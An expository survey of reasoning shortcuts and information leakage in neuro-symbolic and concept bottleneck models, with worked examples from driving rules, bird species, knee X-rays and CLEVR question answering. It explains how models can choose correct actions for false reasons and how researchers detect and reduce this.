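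Under the rules, a car must stop for a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle. It may move forward if there is a green light, a clear road or traffic to follow, but it cannot stop and move forward at once. The dataset has labels for both these concepts and the actions, but developers usually train on the action labels alone and use the concept labels to check the result.

### A correct stop with a false reason

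In Marconato and colleagues' simplified version of the task, the car must stop if a pedestrian or a red light is visible, and otherwise it may go. Suppose the concept extractor has learned to report a red light whenever either is visible, and never to report a pedestrian.

| Pedestrian visible | Red light visible | Correct action | Faulty model reports | Faulty model's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
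| No | No | Go | Neither | Go |
| No | Yes | Stop | Red light | Stop |
| Yes | No | Stop | Red light | Stop |
| Yes | Yes | Stop | Red light | Stop |

The faulty model chooses the correct action in every row. The table covers every possible case, so more images would not expose the error. Another faulty model could swap the two concepts, reporting pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians, and still choose the correct action every time.

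In the third row, the car stops for a pedestrian but gives a red light as its reason. This accurately describes the computation, since the rule did fire on "red light", but there was no red light on the street.

### The same concepts in an ambulance

In 2023 Marconato and colleagues used an autonomous ambulance to show what can go wrong when developers reuse such an extractor with new rules. In an emergency, the ambulance may proceed on red if no pedestrian is in the road. Suppose it takes over the faulty extractor from the car and meets a pedestrian on a street without traffic lights:

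1. The extractor reports "red light: yes" and "pedestrian: no".
2. The emergency rule finds an emergency and no pedestrian, so the exception applies.
3. The ambulance proceeds and drives at the pedestrian.

The log would record that the car was permitted to cross a red light and that nobody was in the road. Every step in the log follows from the rules, and the car with the same extractor would have stopped.

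The danger of confusing red lights with pedestrians depends on the direction of the error. If the extractor labeled every red light as a pedestrian, the ambulance would wait at red lights for people who weren't there. This would defeat the purpose of the exception, but the ambulance wouldn't hit anyone as a result.

BDD-OIA has no emergency images, so Bortolotti and colleagues built a synthetic counterpart, SDD-OIA, with the same concepts and rules. Its generator picks an action, then concepts that lead to it, and renders a 3D traffic scene containing those concepts. When the researchers switched to emergency rules, the F1 score for actions fell from 80 to 62 for DeepProbLog and from 82 to 72 for logic tensor networks. The score of a purely neural classifier built on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, fell from 90 to 81, although its concept score was the lowest of the five systems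 tested. That concept score is less certain than the others because the researchers had to extract the classifier's concepts with a separate tool, which can add noise.

### Actions and concepts scored side by side

The F1 score for a concept such as "red light" combines the share of reported red lights that are real with the share of real red lights that the model reports. The most recent measurements, from *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026), use a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts and a choice between stopping and going forward. The table lists them with the earlier results, on a scale from 0 to 100. The action scores are F1 in the first three rows and accuracy in the others.

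| Data | System | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-OIA, 21 concepts (2023) | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| SDD-OIA (2024) | DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 |
| SDD-OIA (2024) | Logic tensor networks | 82 | 46 |
| BDD-OIA, six concepts (2026) | DeepProbLog, adapted | 76.6 | 30.9 |
| BDD-OIA, six concepts (2026) | Song and Hoehndorf's method | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| BDD-OIA, six concepts (2026) | Network trained with all concept labels | 77.0 | 45.6 |

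In the 2026 experiments, action accuracy is almost useless as a measure of concept quality. When Song and Hoehndorf removed one term from their method's training objective, the concept score fell sharply to 11.3, but the system still chose the correct action 76.6% of the time.

Shortcuts do not account for the whole shortfall in the concept scores. Even with every concept label available for training, the network reached only 45.6, and DeepProbLog reached 60.5 in the 2023 experiments. Some of the remaining error probably comes from difficult images and limited image features, and some comes from the labels. Marconato and colleagues found that, for many images, the annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent. The gap between training with and without concept labels is a fairer estimate of how much training on actions alone lowers the concept scores. That gap is about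 21 points in 2023 and 15 in 2026.

An average over concepts also doesn't show how often a model reported a pedestrian as a red light. The 2023 study offers more direct evidence of shortcuts because it compared the true combinations of concepts with the reported ones. For some actions, DeepProbLog reported the same combination regardless of what was in the scene.

### Counting shortcuts before training

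Suppose the only concepts are pedestrians and red lights. The car may go only when neither is present, so the extractor must report that case correctly. The other three cases all mean stop, and a network that processes the whole image can report any of the three for each of them. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every action right, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts. In 15 of the shortcuts, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian for at least one scene that contains a pedestrian, which could make the ambulance drive at someone.

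With 21 concepts there are about two million combinations, so counting by hand is impractical. Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a tool, countrss, that represents each candidate as a grid of zeros and ones linking true concepts to reported ones. It expresses the requirement that every training label come out right as a logical formula, then uses a model counter (a program that counts a formula's solutions) to find how many grids satisfy it. For a rule that is true only when three bits are all 1, six grids fit when the data include every case. With a single training example, the number rises to 48 if the example is positive and 336 if it is negative.

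The tool handles every task in rsbench except BDD-OIA, which does not meet its technical assumptions. The tool also assumes that the extractor reads each concept separately, so it would miss many of the 27 readings above. For large tasks, it gives only an approximate count.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) addresses the simpler question of whether the rules allow exactly one reading. One quick check is to swap two concept values. If all the constraints still hold, the task has a shortcut. The stop rule fails this check because "pedestrian or red light" means the same as "red light or pedestrian". A task that passes can still have a shortcut, because shortcuts can also merge two concepts. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) treats shortcuts that differ only by a symmetry of the rules as the same failure. A swap is such a symmetry,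 but merging is not, because nobody can recover the two original concepts from the merged one.

These methods show which errors the rules and data permit. Checking whether a particular trained model makes those errors usually requires labelled images.

### Checking a trained model

The most direct check is to compare the model's concepts with labels on a sample of images. When an image shows both a pedestrian and a red light, the output "red light" is correct even if the pedestrian caused it. Images that show only one of the two are much more informative.

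A confusion matrix shows how often the model reports each combination of concepts for each true combination. If most scenes with only a pedestrian fall in the column for "red light alone", an auditor can tell that the model is reporting pedestrians as red lights, which a single F1 score would not reveal.

Bortolotti and colleagues also summarise the matrix as concept collapse, 1 − p/m, where m is the number of possible combinations and p is the number that the model ever outputs. The faulty model in the first table outputs two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. The model that swaps the two concepts outputs all four, so its collapse is 0 even though it mislabels every scene that contains only one of the concepts. A model with low collapse may therefore still have learned poor concepts, but high collapse is a warning sign. DeepProbLog's collapse on SDD-OIA was 0.86.

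Developers who have no concept labels can train several models until all of them predict the actions well, then compare the models' concepts. If one model predicts a red light where another predicts a pedestrian, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are right because, as Marconato and colleagues note, all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

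### Remedies and what they cost

Labelling the concepts is the most dependable remedy, but it is expensive. In the 2023 experiments, it raised DeepProbLog's concept score on BDD-OIA from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible extractor can fit the labelled combinations and still get the rest wrong. Developers can use a large pretrained model to label the concepts instead, but such models also misread basic concepts, and their errors enter the training data.

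Training on several tasks at once can replace concept labels if the tasks depend on the concepts in different ways. Suppose the developers label each scene with the correct action for an ordinary car and for an ambulance in an emergency. A red light alone is now the only scene labeled stop for the car and go for the ambulance, so the extractor has to report it correctly. A pedestrian alone and a pedestrian with a red light still have the same pair of labels, so the extractor can report either scene as the other. This reduces the 27 readings to 2 × 2 = 4. All four detect the pedestrian, so none would lead a vehicle to drive at one, but they can still be wrong about whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present.

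This approach worked very well on digits. In the 2023 study, DeepProbLog's concept score was 0 when it trained on sums, 37.6 on products and 99.8 on both. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists no test of it on BDD-OIA, where somebody would have to supply the second set of labels.

A reconstruction penalty requires the system to redraw its input from the concepts. If the extractor reports both a 2 and a 5 as a 4, the drawing will often be wrong, so the penalty discourages merging concepts. It does not discourage swapping them, because the network that draws the picture can learn the swapped code. The method is impractical for dashcam images because redrawing a pedestrian means first separating the figure from the background, which requires outlines or bounding boxes from people or other software.

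Adding an entropy term takes far less work. It rewards the extractor for using all concept values about equally often across many images. On BDD-OIA it raised the concept score to 48.1 without lowering the action score. However, no theorem guarantees an improvement, and concept values are not equally common on real streets, where stop signs do not appear in half of all images. On the digit task with only even or only odd pairs, DeepProbLog's concept score stayed at 0.1 with either the entropy term alone or concept labels for some of the digits alone. Using both raised it to 88.0.

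Experts can also add rules that separate the confused concepts. For example, a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once helps when a pedestrian crosses in front of a car that has a green light. If the model identifies the green light correctly, it can no longer label the pedestrian a red light. Song and Hoehndorf make such rules soft, so each broken rule multiplies the weight of a combination of concepts by e^(−βλ), where λ is the weight of the rule and β sets the overall strength. If βλ is 2, a combination that includes both red and green keeps about 14% of its weight. A hard rule would reduce that weight to zero, so one mistaken rule could exclude the correct reading.

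The score on the six-concept task rose modestly from 30.9 to 36.2, compared with 33.0 for hard rules. The rules have to address the confusion that actually occurs. On a digit task, most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the one rule about the order of the two digits. A wrong rule that favours a shortcut can steer the system towards that shortcut, even if the rule is soft.

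### Learning from a few labelled examples

Prototypes are meant to provide the benefit of concept labels when very few are available. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) use a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. A concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples. For a new image, the probability of concept c is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance from the image's point to the prototype of c. Training on the rules still moves the points, but an image that resembles the labelled pedestrians is now more likely to be classified as "pedestrian".

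With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's concept score on the even-odd task rose from 4 to 96. The gain on BDD-OIA was much smaller, from 8 to 16 with standard deviations of 13 and 15, after the researchers labelled 126 images with all 21 concepts. The baseline is far below the 39.4 reported in 2023, so the two studies' scores are not comparable. Collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the system used many more combinations of concepts, though most were apparently still wrong. The theory behind prototypes assumes that images of each concept form a separate cluster, which is plausible for digits but much less so for street scenes, where one image contains many things.

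*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with an explicit list of the readings that fit each label. If the method were applied to the car, an image labelled "stop" would have three possible readings. The distances to the prototypes might give a probability of 0.8 for a pedestrian and 0.3 for a red light.

| Reading | Score | Share |
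|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 65% |
| Red light only | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 7% |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 28% |

Adding up the shares gives 93% for a pedestrian and 35% for a red light, and training moves the network towards these values. DeepProbLog's training does much the same arithmetic but starts from an untrained network's guesses, whereas this method's starting values already reflect what a labelled pedestrian looks like. When there are too many readings to list, the method keeps a small set of candidates and repeatedly tries changes to them, favouring those that fit the prototypes better.

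With one labelled example per concept, digit accuracy on the even-odd task was 96%, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searched the readings without prototypes. On small Sudoku boards with handwritten digits, it rose from 32% to 99%. Developers also no longer have to design a separate training objective for each task. Galván-López and colleagues did not test the method on driving. Because it also relies on prototypes, the weak result on BDD-OIA is a reason for caution.

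### Models that report their own doubt

If a shortcut cannot be removed, a model can at least signal which concepts it may have confused, but ordinary systems do this badly. Suppose that an image labelled "stop" could equally well show only a pedestrian or only a red light. Each should get a probability of 50%, but most extractors treat concepts as independent. This implies a 25% chance that neither is present, and so a 25% chance of "go". Training penalises that, so the extractor tends to settle on one reading and give it a high probability.

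A method called bears avoids this by training several extractors and rewarding them for disagreeing about concepts while they all predict the right actions. One may label pedestrians as red lights and another the reverse. Their average is then uncertain about both concepts but confident about green lights, on which they agree. Marconato and colleagues report that 5 to 10 extractors are enough. The more recent NeSyDM trains a single extractor that starts with every concept blank and fills them in over several steps, so that later concepts can depend on earlier ones. In experiments, its uncertainty was at least as accurate as that of bears. Developers can also use the uncertainty to decide which concepts people should label first.

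Whether an investigator can rely on these probabilities depends on their calibration. When a well-calibrated model reports concepts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Song and Hoehndorf measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the six-concept driving task. The gap was 35 percentage points for DeepProbLog, 18 for bears with three extractors and 13 for the network trained with all concept labels. Bears also had a smaller gap than DeepProbLog on two tasks involving digits, but a larger one on a logic task with three bits (18 points versus 11).

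An average gap of 18 points is too large for an investigator to treat "90% red light" as a 90% chance that there was one. Although bears was better calibrated than DeepProbLog, its concept score was lower, at 29.1 against 30.9. An investigator can still use low confidence as a reason to look at the footage, but should not skip it just because confidence is high, since extractors that all learned the same shortcut will agree with one another.

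### What "it stopped because of a red light" supports

Before anyone has checked the concepts, the sentence supports the claim that the program's "red light" symbol was on and that the rule turned it into a stop. If the system usually chooses the right action, something in the scene probably also called for stopping, but the sentence gives no good reason to think it was a red light rather than a pedestrian, a stop sign or another obstacle.

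Suppose an investigator then draws 200 random images from stops logged as caused by a red light alone. If 130 show a red light and 70 show only a pedestrian, the logged reason is true of about 65% of such stops, and the investigator has to check the footage for each disputed case. If 196 show a red light, the rate is 98%, with a margin of error from about 95% to 99%. The investigator can then reasonably rely on the log to establish that there was a red light at stops under similar conditions, but a sample from dry days doesn't justify relying on it in snow.

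Even then, the extractor may have responded to something other than the light. Red lights usually come with a row of waiting cars, and an extractor that detects the row would do well on the same sample. To test this, the investigator can edit the image so that the light is green and the cars stay where they are. If the model still reports a red light, the cars or something else in the scene produced the report.

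The ambulance's safety depends on the report "no pedestrian", so testing the ambulance requires a different sample. Checking reported red lights reveals pedestrians whom the extractor mistook for red lights, but not those it mistook for something else or overlooked. To measure how often the model misses pedestrians, the investigator has to start from images that contain them and count how many the model reports.

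## Identifying birds from named features

Some systems train on concept labels from the start, not just as a remedy for shortcuts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older design that does this and gave it its current name. They tested it on two tasks. One is to assign a photographed bird to one of 200 species using 112 yes-or-no features, such as wing colour and beak shape. The other is to grade arthritis in a knee X-ray on a four-level scale using ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

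A concept extractor predicts the features, and a classifier then predicts the bird's species or the knee's grade from those predictions alone. The classifier is the reasoning component, and its rules are learned from data rather than written by hand. For birds, it is a weighted sum of the feature values, and for knees, it is a small neural network.

The 11,788 bird photos come from a public dataset called CUB. Its annotators labelled each photo separately, but the labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most photos of crows were labelled "black wings", every photo of a crow got that label, even those where the wings are hidden. The X-rays kept their individual labels.

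### Three ways to train the two parts

In independent training, the extractor learns to predict the labelled concepts from images, and the classifier learns from the true concepts. The classifier receives predicted concepts only once the system is in use. Sequential training starts with the same extractor but trains the classifier on its predictions, so the classifier can adapt to the extractor's usual errors. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

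error on the final label + λ × error on the concepts.

The smaller λ is, the further the extractor's concepts can move from their labels when that improves the prediction of the final label.

| Training | Wrong species | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network without concept labels | 17.5% | 0.441 |

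The knee error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3. On birds, all three bottleneck models got about 3% of the concepts wrong. When the researchers pasted the birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched the species, the bottleneck models had error rates of about 48 to 50%, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. Using readable concepts seemed to reduce accuracy little or not at all.

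### How a yellow belly can identify a species

Suppose two species both have a yellow belly, and the extractor outputs 0.6 for "yellow belly" on photos of the first and 0.9 on photos of the second. A reader of the form sees "yellow belly: yes" in both cases, and both outputs count as correct when the extractor's accuracy is measured. But the classifier receives the numbers, so it can learn that 0.6 means the first species and 0.9 means the second.

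This is leakage: the classifier still computes the species from the concept values alone, but its output no longer depends only on the named features, because the two birds have the same feature and get different outputs. The higher number might reflect a brighter belly, which is at least relevant to the named feature, or it might reflect the beak or the trees in the background. The concept values don't show which. Unlike the shortcuts that arise under fixed rules, leakage can occur when every concept is correct.

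*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) helps explain why this happens by distinguishing sufficient representations from minimal ones. A representation of a concept is sufficient if it contains all the information about the concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Concept labels push the extractor towards sufficiency, but the usual training objective doesn't require minimality. In joint training, extra information about the species even reduces the error.

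### Experiments that revealed leakage

One way to detect leakage is to remove most of the concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade knees from one finding at a time. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, not much worse than the 0.42 they reached with all ten findings. A classifier given the true value of the same single finding had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The predicted finding therefore contained far more information about the grade than the true one. Independent and sequential models had errors close to that classifier's, although the sequential model did slightly better than the classifier on nine of the ten findings.

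Researchers can also use concepts that are irrelevant to the answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a model that predicts whether a digit is odd or even from the concepts "4" and "5", using data without any 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts is always "no", which can't help distinguish odd digits from even ones, but the model's graded concept predictions still helped. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same effect on artificial data whose concepts contain no information about the label. Accuracy was high with graded values but fell to near 0.5, the level expected from uninformative concepts, with yes-or-no values.

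In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the features that annotators had marked in each individual photo. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, whereas bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. A model that uses only the named features could still score above 37.5%, because the annotations contain errors and a network may detect differences of degree that yes-or-no annotations omit. Still, the gap is large enough to ask where the rest of the accuracy comes from.

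### Predicting the belly from the head

Some of the information a model uses to predict these features comes from the wrong part of the picture. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps of the pixels that most affected the prediction of each feature. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. They cautioned that the heat-map methods might be unsuited to the task.

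Heat-map results depend on the method used to produce them. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of each heat map fell inside the correct body part. On birds, the share for the same six models was 26 to 40% with one method and 53 to 68% with another. Tests that alter the image are more reliable. In the paper's synthetic pictures, which swap one of a species' features for another, the models detected the new feature in only 28 to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance.

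Saralajew and colleagues tested a concept embedding model, a popular variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers but shows the user a single score. They blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. This lowered the concept's score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random area did, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone watching the concept scores could not have told why the prediction changed.

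The species-wide labels encourage this behaviour. Every photo of a species has the same 112 labels, so a network that recognises the species can predict them all without detecting any of the features. The annotations of individual photos match the species-wide labels only about 82% of the time, but the models' predictions match them about 95% of the time. Annotators' mistakes explain part of this difference, but a model that predicted only the features visible in each photo would be unlikely to reach 95%.

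Saralajew and colleagues tested how much the models relied on distant parts of the image by building a version that computes each concept from a single 33 × 33 pixel patch. A simple classifier's accuracy at identifying species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the annotated features support. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4%, because some shapes and patterns don't fit in a small patch.

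Even these local models often used the wrong patch. Their strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head is very distinctive, so the models used it to infer features of the body, wings and tail. Training on the labels of individual photos lowered the figure for head concepts to 59% and raised the one for body concepts to 46%.

### Measuring leakage

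Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a leakage score for each concept. Let c be the true concept, ĉ the predicted value and y the final label. The score is

I(ĉ; y) / H(y) − I(c; y) / H(y),

or zero if this is negative. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

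Suppose there are four equally common species, so H(y) is 2 bits, and two of them have yellow bellies. Knowing the true belly colour halves the possibilities, which gives 1 bit of information about the species. If the extractor outputs 0.6 for one yellow-bellied species, 0.9 for the other and 0.1 for the remaining two, its output gives 1.5 bits on average. The leakage score is 1.5/2 − 1/2 = 0.25.

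A second score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about one another than the true concepts do. Parisini and colleagues compared both scores with the accuracy that models lose when a person supplies the true concepts. Across eight settings, the correlation was 0.49 to 0.84 for the first score and 0.41 to 0.86 for the second. They also identified conditions that increase leakage:

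- The weight λ on the concept labels is low.
- The concept values can hold much more information than the labels, as when an unbounded number or a list of numbers stands for a yes or no.
- The list of concepts omits something the task needs. This raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- The classifier is too simple for the true rule, so the extractor does part of its work. This raised leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

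*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage by starting with the concepts least related to the label, adding the others one by one, and checking at each stage whether the predicted values are more useful than the true ones. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their own leakage estimate depended on the kind of classifier used to compute it.

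A low score is also not enough to show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from the concepts, so its concept values don't need to contain surplus information, and its score is the lowest because they contain none.

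### What yes-or-no concepts cost

The simplest fix is to round every concept's value to 1 (yes) or 0 (no) before the classifier receives it. Values of 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1, so the classifier can no longer use the difference between them. Alshami and colleagues compared three models of this kind with three that use graded values or lists of numbers. PartImageNet and Pascal-Part are collections of photos with labelled object parts.

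| Data | Yes-or-no concepts | Graded concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and even a classifier given the true concepts reaches about 12% accuracy. An accuracy of 9 to 10% is therefore close to the most these concepts can support, and models that score above 70% must get most of their accuracy from other information. Pascal-Part has four concepts per class, so the number of concepts is less likely to be the problem there. Yes-or-no models are also harder to train.

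Rounding the answers barely lowers accuracy on birds when the labels are species-wide. This is only limited reassurance, because the 112 answers then form a code that can identify the species however the network obtained them. Saralajew and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify 69.0% of birds from a joint model's graded concepts and 68.5% from the rounded ones. When they trained the model on labels for individual photos, the figures were 57.2% and 52.1%. Rounding removes the difference between 0.6 and 0.9, but it preserves a pattern of answers that the network inferred from the species. The leakage score also fails to detect such a pattern, because it treats the species-wide labels as the truth.

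Sequential training is another proposed repair. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats it as free of leakage, because errors in predicting the species never influence the extractor, and reports 73.75% accuracy on birds with all 112 concepts and 72.09% with 16. Parisini and colleagues disagree, citing earlier evidence that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones. Their view is more convincing for graded values, because the extractor's outputs may differ between the two yellow-bellied species even if nobody trained it to distinguish them, and the classifier can use that difference.

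### Correcting a concept by hand

A radiologist may notice that a bottleneck model has mistaken a flaw in a knee image for a bone spur. The radiologist can correct that concept's value inside the model and have the classifier recompute the grade. If the model uses the concept as its name implies, the correction should usually improve the answer.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted values with true ones. Correcting two findings reduced the error on the knee task from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the bird task also improved substantially, but only after several groups of features were corrected. Independent models benefited most because their classifiers had been trained on true concepts.

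Corrections can also make a model worse. In the yellow-belly example, a person might raise the first species' 0.6 to 1 because the belly is definitely yellow. The classifier would then be more likely to choose the second species. Koh and colleagues found that corrections slightly increased the error on the X-rays when λ was 0.01. Parisini and colleagues tested two models that had perfect scores on both concepts and labels for synthetic images of 3D shapes. When they set every concept to its true value, one model remained perfect, but the other, trained with a lower λ, dropped to about 33% accuracy.

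How well corrections work also depends on the form of the concept values. Koh and colleagues' best bird classifier used unbounded scores, which have no natural value for "yes", so to correct a concept to "yes" the researchers substituted a score near the top of the range seen in training. Using probabilities instead made corrections work better but raised the error rate before any corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%. On the X-rays, corrections helped less when the classifier was a weighted sum, and the researchers could not explain why.

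Any model that fails this test has a problem, but passing doesn't rule out leakage. Concept embedding models, for example, have two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Training often includes random corrections that always select the true list, so the model can improve its results by putting extra information about the species into whichever list is true for that image. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on birds and on one synthetic task, but not on three others. When this happens, a correction improves the answer partly by giving the classifier the hidden information.

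### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage rather than eliminate it, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list cannot be accurate. It proposes keeping the additional information separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes, so that correcting a concept leaves the rest intact.

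To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for wrong labels when all the concepts have their true values. In a test with only 22 bird concepts, a model with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without them. It also responded well to corrections. The model's five most heavily weighted inputs for each species included, on average, 4.3 of the five that the model without leakage relied on most. Without the penalty, the average overlap was 2.0.

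Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger of leakage with a medical example. In a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, the concept "tumor grade" might also encode whether the cancer has spread. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change that information too. Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty addresses this problem, and the results show that a leaky model can be both accurate and correctable. But Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such a model's explanations are partial. They can support an auditor's claim that "black wings" affected the output, but not a claim that the listed features were the whole reason for it.

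### Concepts named by pretrained models

Label-free models do not need concept labels. Typically, a language model suggests descriptive phrases such as "red wing", and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well an image matches each phrase. A classifier then learns to predict the image's class from these scores. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* lists a label-free model with 74.06% accuracy on birds, but describes the model's concepts as "semantically ambiguous for intervention" because they may not match the features that experts use.

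Marra and colleagues warn that the concepts can inherit mismatched meanings from the pretrained models, and there is some evidence that they do. Saralajew and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jeon and colleagues in which label-free concept scores kept 87 to 90% of their value after the relevant region disappeared from the image. If the score for "red wing" barely changes when the wing is gone, it mostly measures something else. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests models by shuffling the concepts. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than guess. The paper reports strong leakage in a label-free model, whose classifier picks up class information from the graded scores.

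Alshami and colleagues examined five models that learn without concept labels, including some whose patterns are discovered first and named afterwards. The image regions behind a given concept were often dissimilar. Two measures of whether each concept has a single meaning gave conflicting results. By one, based on a vision-language model's descriptions of the regions, most concepts mixed several meanings. By the other, which grouped the regions by appearance, most had a single meaning, in line with earlier user studies. Neither measure shows whether the names are right, since a concept that consistently responds to beaks could still be named "red wing". Parisini and colleagues suggest testing these models on data that people have already labelled, which would allow a direct comparison.

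### Learning the concepts and the rule together

When the reasoning component also learns, its errors can compensate for errors in the concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues studied this in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), using a model that predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. Suppose the training pairs are two even digits, two odd digits, and an odd digit followed by an even one. The concept extractor could output 1 for any odd digit and 0 for any even one, and the reasoning component could subtract the second value from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which are all correct, but an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which is wrong.

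Learning the rule greatly increases the number of possible errors. With digits from 0 to 4, this task has 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if it is learned.

Bortolotti and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model can still recover both the concepts and the rule from final labels alone. Their theorem makes much the same assumptions as the identifiability theorem for fixed rules, including extremality, and also requires that no wrong combination of a deterministic extractor and a deterministic rule fits the training data. Any model that fits the data perfectly then has the right concepts and the right rule, though the concepts' names may differ. For example, it may label every 3 as "7" if its rule also treats "7" as 3.

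Ordinary digit addition has no such wrong combinations. A bottleneck model trained on it without concept labels had F1 scores of 98 for sums, 99 for digits and 100 for the learned rule. When the same kind of model had to predict only whether the sum was odd, it scored 90 for the answers but 9 for the digits and 54 for the rule.

Labelling the concepts helps, but the model can still learn the wrong rule. A model trained on the three kinds of pair above, with labels for every digit, scored 97 on familiar kinds of pair and 40 on even-odd pairs. Its even-odd score rose to 97 only when the researchers also trained the classifier directly on true digits and their correct answers.

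If two concepts always occur together in the training data, the classifier can use either. With species-wide labels, this is a serious problem for birds. If every yellow-bellied species in the data also has black wings, a classifier could identify those species by their wings alone, and its accuracy on them would not reveal that it had ignored the belly. The bird photos also violate the theorem's assumption that each input determines its concepts, since the colour of a bird's legs can't be determined from a photo in which they are hidden.

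## Answering questions about pictures by running a program

Different questions about pictures require different calculations, whereas a bird classifier applies the same rule to every photo. Some systems therefore translate each question into a short program and run it. Their intermediate state is the program and the value it produces at each line.

The classic example is NS-VQA. Yi, Wu and colleagues tested it in *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018) on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with machine-generated questions based on 90 templates.

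### One question, line by line

NS-VQA has two neural parts. One finds the objects in the image and enters their properties in a table, and the other turns the question into a sequence of operations. Ordinary Python code then runs the operations on the table. A small scene might produce this table:

| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape | Place from left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | red | metal | cube | 1 |
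| B | small | blue | rubber | sphere | 2 |
| C | large | green | rubber | cylinder | 3 |
| D | large | grey | metal | cube | 4 |

The question "What colour is the metal object to the left of the large cylinder?" becomes an eight-line program:

| Operation | Value after this line |
|---|---|
| Scene (take all objects) | A, B, C, D |
| Filter size: large | C, D |
| Filter shape: cylinder | C |
| Unique (take the only object) | C |
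| Relate: left | A, B |
| Filter material: metal | A |
| Unique | A |
| Query colour | red |

The Python code never receives the image, so the answer depends only on the table and the program. NS-VQA was trained on 4,000 labelled scenes, 270 questions with known programs, and a larger set of questions with only their answers. It then answered 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people.

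CLEVR suits this method unusually well because its questions were generated from programs made of the same operations. Delvecchio and colleagues exclude synthetic datasets tailored to a new method from their comparisons for a similar reason. NS-VQA's best score was 67.8% on questions that people wrote about CLEVR scenes.

Yi and colleagues also tested whether the table's shape entries actually recorded shape. They trained the network on scenes where cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9% on scenes with the colours reversed, because the network had learned to judge shape by colour. It would enter a blue cylinder in the table as a cube, and the program would then correctly carry out its steps on the false entry. Retraining the network on 1,000 reversed scenes raised its accuracy on reversed scenes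 to 98.9% but lowered its accuracy on the original ones to 64.9%.

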